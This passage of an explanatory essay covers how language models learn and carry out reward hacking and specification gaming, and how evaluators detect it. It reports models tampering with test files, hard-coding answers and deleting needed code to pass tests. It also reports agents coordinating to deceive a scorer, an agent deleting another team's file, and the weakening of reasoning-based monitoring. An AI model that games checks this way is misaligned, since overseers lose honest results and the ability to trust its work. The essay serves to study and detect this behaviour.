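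The cheat was the shorter program here, but that depended on the number of tests. The task has 46 visible tests, and the cheat uses about 63 lines for each. If the cheat grew in proportion, it would be longer than the genuine compiler at 126 tests. In the sensor example, the function is 36 characters long with `return 12` and 63 with the one-line mean, but storing the answers to 100 different lists would take thousands of characters. The organisers of Google's code golf contest relied on the same effect.

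Cheating can also take a great deal of effort, in which case it doesn't reflect a preference for simple solutions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive its automatic scorer.

A short solution isn't necessarily a cheat. For example, the 11-token Lean proof that $abc = -56$ proves exactly the same statement as the 214-token proof. A program that is unusually short or unusually long is worth testing on new inputs.

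### Learning to cheat from demonstrations

Researchers usually discuss gaming the test as a problem of reinforcement learning, but a model can also learn to do it by imitation if some of its demonstrators cheated.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for studying this. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, it could answer 3 × 7 + 5. It can edit both the answer file and the test file, so it can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files until the test passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right. Cheating means getting the proxy reward without the true reward.

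The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding them for passing the test and for correct formatting. Only two learned to cheat, while the others got better at the puzzles.

They then took the models that hadn't cheated, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as is common practice. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed because o4-mini cheated, which it occasionally did when it couldn't find an answer.

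After fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated, as we would expect from good imitators of a demonstrator who rarely cheats. Cheating increased within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. For two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, cheating rates peaked at 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation.

To see how this can happen, suppose cheats always pass, honest answers pass half the time, and each round of training multiplies the ratio of cheats to honest answers by the ratio of their pass rates. The ratio then doubles every round, unless the model never cheats to begin with, in which case it stays at zero. If cheats start at 1.2% of answers, they make up 61% after seven rounds and 93% after ten.

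When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and changed nothing else, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence that the demonstrations were responsible for the cheating. The model trained without them solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any version the researchers tried.

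The demonstrations also seem to have taught a particular way to cheat. The same Qwen model, fine-tuned on the contaminated examples, nearly always tampered with the test. A smaller one that discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle instead. The larger model cheated in 96.3% of its answers at a sampling temperature of 0 and 85.0% at 1.

About 1% was enough for some models, but not all. Llama 3.1 8B saw the same examples and hardly ever cheated, and some smaller models stayed below 20%. These were also small models on a toy task with an unusually exposed test. The habit still carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises that didn't expose its test in the same way. Among the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated, as judged by another model, rose from 3% before any of this training to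 38% afterwards. On these exercises, the 7-billion-parameter model cheated mostly by writing the expected answers into its code.

In these experiments, models trained by imitation cheated about as rarely as the demonstrators did, and training on the reward then made cheating common. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw reinforcement learning favor one demonstrated method over another, but both methods in their study were honest.

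Cheating can also spread by imitation, without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents based on six frontier models could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated themselves. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with no submissions to copy, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

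The instructions may partly explain why that 32% is high. In the experiment on how cheating starts, Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. An agent could fairly take that instruction as a description of what the user wants. The instructions don't explain the jump from 32% to 70% as well, since the difference was in the example the agents had seen.

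### How often current models cheat

The most recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are nine of the 20 models, including some figures that Faisal reports:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
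| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the small differences near the top may be due to chance. The difference between 4% and 60% is far too large for that.

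Gray Swan also counts behaviour other than exploiting tests, such as agents reaching a goal in a way that undermines it or crossing a boundary they should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is a different kind of bad behaviour from writing a function that works only on [10, 12, 14], so the table doesn't measure how often a model will write code that games a test suite.

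On cybersecurity tasks run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), five slightly older models had cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the model that reviews the runs may miss some cases.

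Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% on the same scenarios. As with code length, this wide spread makes later training a more likely cause than the human-written text the models learned from. Zhao and colleagues cite supporting evidence from a benchmark by Thaman, in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

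## How evaluators can tell the cases apart

Alignment, drift and specification gaming can all produce the same one-line mean, so evaluators need several checks to tell them apart. The easier checks examine a single solution, and evaluators can use the results to decide what to look for in the checks on the model, which take more work.

### Name the measure and match for function

The evaluator should choose a simplicity measure, such as the number of Python tokens, before seeing any results. Anyone who chooses afterwards can often find a measure that gives the answer they wanted.

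The evaluator next runs the model's and the demonstrators' solutions on the same inputs and groups those that give the same outputs. Differences in length within a group reflect only how the code is written, but a shorter solution in a different group does a different job and may lack a protective step. A study that keeps only matching solutions can measure a preference for brevity fairly, but it excludes the most important omissions.

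How reliably evaluators can tell the cases apart depends on the inputs they test. To build the tests for *ProgramBench*, Yang and colleagues had an agent run each original program on varied inputs and record its behaviour. They discarded any test that a dummy program could pass and used an automatic check to flag weak tests, such as those that looked only for a short piece of text in the output. Even with good tests, a match shows only that two programs agree on the inputs tested. For proofs, Lean's kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody has to check that the statement expresses the intended claim.

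### Put the missing part back

The evaluator now adds the omitted part to the model's solution, changes nothing else, and looks for inputs where the two versions behave differently.

*Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) describes suspicious solutions from GSO, a benchmark that asks models to make real software faster without breaking it. In one case, a Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a Python library, by deleting the code that registered certain new classes. The tests still passed, but Python could no longer save objects of those classes to a file. Anyone who restored the deleted code and tried to save an object would see the difference immediately.

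Random inputs can easily miss a difference like this. Suppose that 1 sensor list in 1,000 contains a -999. A random list has a 0.999 chance of not containing one, so $n$ independent lists all lack it with probability $0.999^n$. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one -999, the evaluator needs

$$1 - 0.999^n \geq 0.95, \quad \text{so} \quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

If each random test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including -999, it takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. For any rare input with probability $p$, the number of tests is roughly $3/p$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about -3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. With 770 random tests, the median number in *ProgramBench*, the chance of including a -999 would be only 54%.

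An evaluator who knows what is missing can do much better. The filter contains the condition `r != -999`, so a single list containing -999 is enough to test for it.

In another GSO case, a library for handling datasets has a fast way to fetch rows that works only if the row numbers are consecutive. The expert's version checked every number, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's checked only the first, middle and last. The list [0, 1, 2, 7, 4] passes that check, and the library returns row 3 instead of row 7. If a tester drew five different row numbers at random from 0 to 99, only about 1 list in 10,000 would expose the fault. The tester would need about 30,000 lists to be reasonably sure of finding it, while somebody reading the code could write a failing list in a minute.

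A difference shows that the missing part does something, but not that anyone wants it. If there is no difference, the part may still be useful, for example as a comment for colleagues or a `std::move` that only makes the code faster.

### Change whether the missing part matters

To find out about the model's tendencies, the evaluator has to give it many tasks, some where the part matters and some where it doesn't. The two versions of each task should otherwise be as similar as possible. For the sensor function, they might end like this:

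- "The sensor writes -999 on failure, and nothing has removed these values."
- "The sensor writes -999 on failure, and `load()` has removed these values."

Both sentences mention -999 and have the same number of words, so the model can't be responding to the length of the request or to the mere mention of missing values.

If the model omits the filter about equally often in both kinds of task, and more often than the demonstrators did when the filter was necessary, its behavior fits the definition of drift. Ten raw-data tasks can be enough to reveal a large difference. A model that omits necessary filters 5% of the time has a 98.8% chance of omitting at most two in ten tasks, while one that omits them 95% of the time has the same chance of omitting at least eight. Smaller differences take far more tasks to detect. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the omission rates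 are 50% and 30%, evaluators need about 93 tasks of each kind.

The evaluator should then repeat the raw-data tasks with a -999 in the visible tests. The description already mentions missing values, so a model that starts writing the filter only after this change is probably gaming the tests.

This experiment can't show that the model understands why the filter matters. The model might have learned to react to the words "nothing has removed", so the evaluator should vary the wording as well. It might also recognise the test and behave differently from usual.

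### Use held-out and perturbed tests

A *held-out test* checks the same specification with cases the model couldn't see. A *perturbed test* changes something that shouldn't affect a genuine solution.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) uses perturbed tests on logic puzzles about trains. The model sees a list of trains and their cars and has to write a rule for which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." Some models instead listed the answers, writing the equivalent of "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which gets every label right. The perturbed test renames the trains and keeps everything else the same, so the real rule still works but the list of answers fails.

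*ImpossibleBench* goes further by making the tests contradict the written task. For the sensor function, a test might require 13 as the mean of [10, 12, 14]. The instructions tell the model to prioritize the written task, so a model that passes has followed the test instead. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of contradictory tasks based on real software projects. But on a set of short problems, stricter instructions cut its rate from 92% to 1%, so a single rate depends on the instructions as well as the model.

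Honest solutions can also fail a perturbed test, for example because of an ordinary bug. How much a failure proves therefore depends on how common gaming is. Suppose, with invented rates, that 10% of short solutions are gaming the tests, and that a perturbed test fails 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{gaming} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.08}{0.125} = 64\%$$

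$$P(\text{gaming} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.02}{0.875} \approx 2\%$$

So more than a third of the solutions that fail are honest. If only 1% of short solutions were gaming, a solution that failed would have a 14% chance of being one of them, and if 60% were, the chance would be 96%. Gray Swan's published cheating rates cover about that range, so the same failure should be much weaker evidence of gaming for some models than for others.

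Evaluators also have good reason to check the test before blaming the model, because models may cheat when a faulty test rejects honest solutions. One contest problem asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions, but its test for the simplest input accepts only (20250126, 1), so an honest solution is almost certain to fail. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight recent models on nine problems with faults like this, and they cheated in 23.6% of runs. On nine problems with sound tests, the rate was close to zero. The 23.6% is too high for models in general, because Gomez had dropped six others that rarely cheated.

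Gomez also gave the models a tool for reporting faulty tests and a written policy against cheating, which together cut the rate to 5.3%. Cheating is better evidence of a persistent tendency when the model has an honest alternative than when it has no other way to pass.

### Ask the demonstrators

None of these tests can determine whether the demonstrators would endorse an omission. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier method that found patches that behaved differently from the developers' own. Reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the patches they examined as wrong, and they couldn't judge most of them either way. Demonstrators are better placed to judge an omission because they know what they were trying to do.

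The evaluator should show people both versions in random order, without saying who wrote which, and ask which they would accept. The evaluator should then explain the difference ("on raw data, the shorter one returns -325 for [10, -999, 14]") and ask again. If many people change their minds, their first answers mostly showed that they hadn't noticed the missing filter.

Evaluators should also show the demonstrators how often the model omits the filter on clean data and on raw data, so that they can judge the habit as well as the single function. Evaluators can't find the millions of people who wrote the pretraining text, so they have to ask similar people instead.

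### Compare the model before and after reinforcement learning

An evaluator who has copies of the model from different stages of training can find out when a habit appeared by giving each copy the same tasks at the same temperature, but this won't show whether the habit is good.

Helff and colleagues trained two identical models by reinforcement learning, changing only the program that scored the answers. One scorer checked the labels on the original trains, and the other checked them after renaming. The model trained with the first scorer increasingly wrote lists of answers that failed after renaming, while the other model almost never did. The experiment covered only one kind of puzzle, but it is much better evidence about the cause than their comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which differ in many other ways.

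Evaluators need many samples from the earlier copy, because reinforcement learning can amplify a habit that was very rare. In *Countdown-Code*, about 1.2% of the demonstrations cheated. If a fine-tuned model cheats at that rate, 50 samples have a 55% chance of containing no cheats, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the habit began with reinforcement learning. By the same calculation as for the -999s, the evaluator needs about 250 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one cheat.

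### The sensor function from start to finish

Suppose a lab notices that its model nearly always returns the one-line mean. The evaluator measures simplicity in Python tokens, so the one-line mean counts as simpler than the version that filters out -999. But putting the filter back changes the result for lists that contain -999, so the model isn't just writing the same function more briefly.

The evaluator then gives programmers and two copies of the model a large set of averaging tasks. These invented figures are the percentages of functions without the filter:

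| Data and visible tests | Programmers | Model after fine-tuning | Model after reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean data, [10, 12, 14] | 90% | 62% | 92% |
| Raw data, [10, 12, 14] | 30% | 58% | 88% |
| Raw data, with [10, -999, 14] added | 5% | 55% | 4% |
| Raw data, user asks for the filter | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The programmers omit the filter in 60% of functions across the first two rows, if clean and raw data are equally common. The fine-tuned model has learned that overall rate but not when the filter matters, which is drift. It can write the filter when asked, so it isn't omitting the filter because it lacks the ability.

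After reinforcement learning, when the data is raw, the model omits the filter for -999 values 88% of the time if the visible tests don't check for it and 4% of the time if they do, which is the pattern for specification gaming. The model hasn't hard-coded the answer, because its one-line mean still passes when the evaluator changes the numbers in the visible test. The 88% of functions that lack the filter fail a held-out test that includes a -999.

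Finally, the programmers see both versions with the difference explained. Most prefer the one-line mean for clean data, and most want the filter for raw data, including many who had left it out themselves. So the model's functions for clean data are mostly the ones the programmers would choose, but the programmers wouldn't endorse how it decides whether to include the filter. If the model had omitted the filter for clean data and kept it for raw data regardless of what the tests contained, the same one-line mean would have been evidence of alignment.

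### How well model judges detect gaming

This procedure takes a lot of work, so researchers often ask another model to judge whether a solution games the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems in a folder where they could read and edit the visible tests. It compared model judges, held-out tests and a check for edited test files, and people reviewed the solutions that any of these flagged.

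The judges saw only the problem and the final code. GPT-5 judged 308 submissions from two of the agents, including 12 confirmed cheats. On problems with sound tests, it made one false accusation and missed no cheats. This is encouraging, but the published rates imply that only four of the cheats were on those problems. The researchers also assumed that almost all the unflagged solutions were honest. On the nine problems with faulty tests, GPT-5 made two false accusations and missed two cheats.

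Judges do worse on longer and messier work. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software projects. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges on 5,021 examples from several datasets. The best were right about 93% of the time, but the four strongest judges with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long runs with tools. The six were mostly small, cheap models, so the best current models may do better.

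False accusation rates in *RH-Detect* ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. If the perturbed test in the earlier calculation failed 35.3% of honest solutions instead of 5%, a failure would mean only a 20% chance of gaming.

Using more judges doesn't necessarily settle the question. In a separate *ProgramBench* experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. Nine judges looked for signs that a model had found the original source code or just wrapped the original program. A majority of the judges flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, but the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks. Yang and colleagues concluded that reliable detection "remains elusive" and kept the internet off for the main benchmark.

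The disagreement figures may make the judges look worse than they are. If "disagreed" means that the vote wasn't unanimous, nine judges who each err independently on 6% to 9% of cases would disagree about as often as reported, and their majority would almost always be right. But the same cases tend to be hard for different models. In *BaitBench (2026)*, two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. When people labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases, the judges' shared verdict matched the human label in only 18 of 23. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

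### Why held-out tests did badly in *EvilGenie*

Held-out tests added little beyond the judges in *EvilGenie*. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were cheats and three were *heuristics*, which work on many inputs without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristics passed all the visible and held-out tests.

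This seems to conflict with the case for held-out tests, and with SpecBench, where hidden tests exposed large gaps. One reason is that Gabor and colleagues held out a random 30% of each problem's existing tests, up to a maximum of ten, so the held-out tests missed the same kinds of cases as the visible ones. If none of a function's 30 tests contains a -999, no random split can reveal a missing filter, and if exactly one does, it has a 30% chance of being held out. SpecBench's hidden tests, by contrast, deliberately combined features that most visible tests checked separately.

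Contest problems are also unusually easy to judge. The whole task fits on a page and the solution is usually one short file, so a judge can see whether the code solves the problem. In a large project, the reason for a filter may be in a file the judge never reads.

The two methods also detect different things. A judge looking for gaming should clear a programmer who honestly forgot about -999, while a good held-out test should fail that programmer's function. That failure is a false alarm if the evaluator is looking for gaming, but the right result if the evaluator is looking for a lost protective step. *EvilGenie* is therefore good evidence against using a random split to identify cheats, but it provides little evidence about whether well-chosen held-out tests can find missing content.

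### Better criteria for judges and tests

Judges and tests both work better when they are given something specific to look for. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis (2026)* found that successful judges usually pointed to specific code, and that comparing it with a legitimate alternative helped. Judges also tended to excuse very poor solutions as mere engineering deficiencies. This is sometimes correct, because an honest but weak programmer can write the same code.

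Shetty and Jain's detector gives GPT-5 a case file with the tests, an expert's patch, the model's patch and written criteria for what counts as gaming. It asks for a verdict several times and takes the majority. On average, it flagged 30% of attempts, and 18% of all attempts were flagged but passed the correctness tests. Shetty and Jain acknowledge that what counts as gaming can be surprisingly ambiguous. For example, they count the three-number check for consecutive rows as gaming, but a careless programmer might have written it too. Adding [0, 1, 2, 7, 4] to the visible tests and seeing whether the model then writes a full check would help settle whether it was gaming or carelessness.

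*TestJack* relies on tests instead of a verdict. An agent turns the written task into a checklist of requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover. It then reads the submitted code, looks for branches that no test runs and for stored answers, and writes a new test for each suspected fault. The new test counts against the submission only if:

- it checks something the task requires;
- the reference solution passes it;
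- the submission fails it.

A second agent reviews the first condition without relying on the reference solution, which protects solutions that differ from it in harmless ways. For the sensor function, a test with -999 would count if the task said to ignore missing values. If the task said only "average these readings", the reviewer might blame the instructions instead.

Yao and colleagues applied this to 4,487 submissions that had passed their official tests, and rejected 34.4%. They rejected only 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with nearly a third in the *SWE-Proof* audit of similar Python repairs. The models differed, but the gap also suggests that the result can depend on how strictly the auditors define a requirement.

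Tests written after reading a submission seem to find many more problems than tests written beforehand. A lighter version of *TestJack*, which audits a few submissions and reuses the resulting tests, caught 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit rejected, while a method that writes all its tests beforehand caught 9.9%. This comparison favours *TestJack* because its own full audit is the standard, and that audit rejected only about half of the submissions that the lighter version rejected. The difference is still large enough to suggest that reading the code first helps.

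The reference solution can never fail this kind of audit, because every test has to pass on it. *TestJack* can therefore find missing content in a model's code, but it can't show that models omit more than people do. To show that, the auditors would also have to search human solutions for faults just as hard, using the same rules.

### When there is less reasoning to read

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and this can be the most direct evidence of why they left something out. If a model writes that an earlier program removed the -999s, that suggests a very different motive than if it writes that the tests don't contain any, even if it produces the one-line mean in both cases.

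Evaluators may be losing this evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining makes models better at reasoning without writing down the steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give models more control over what they write in their reasoning.

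Shorter reasoning is a simpler output, and a user waiting for an answer may welcome it. But it makes the work harder for whoever later has to find out why the filter is missing.

It is hard to say how much evaluators lose without the model's reasoning. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from the material, one strong judge became slightly worse at ranking cheats above honest answers, while a weaker one improved. But many of the cheats in their data, such as a rewritten scoring function, are visible in the code or the actions, whereas a missing filter leaves no such trace. If the missing filter doesn't appear in the model's reasoning either, the evaluator has to change the data and the tests over many runs and watch what the model does, instead of reading one explanation.
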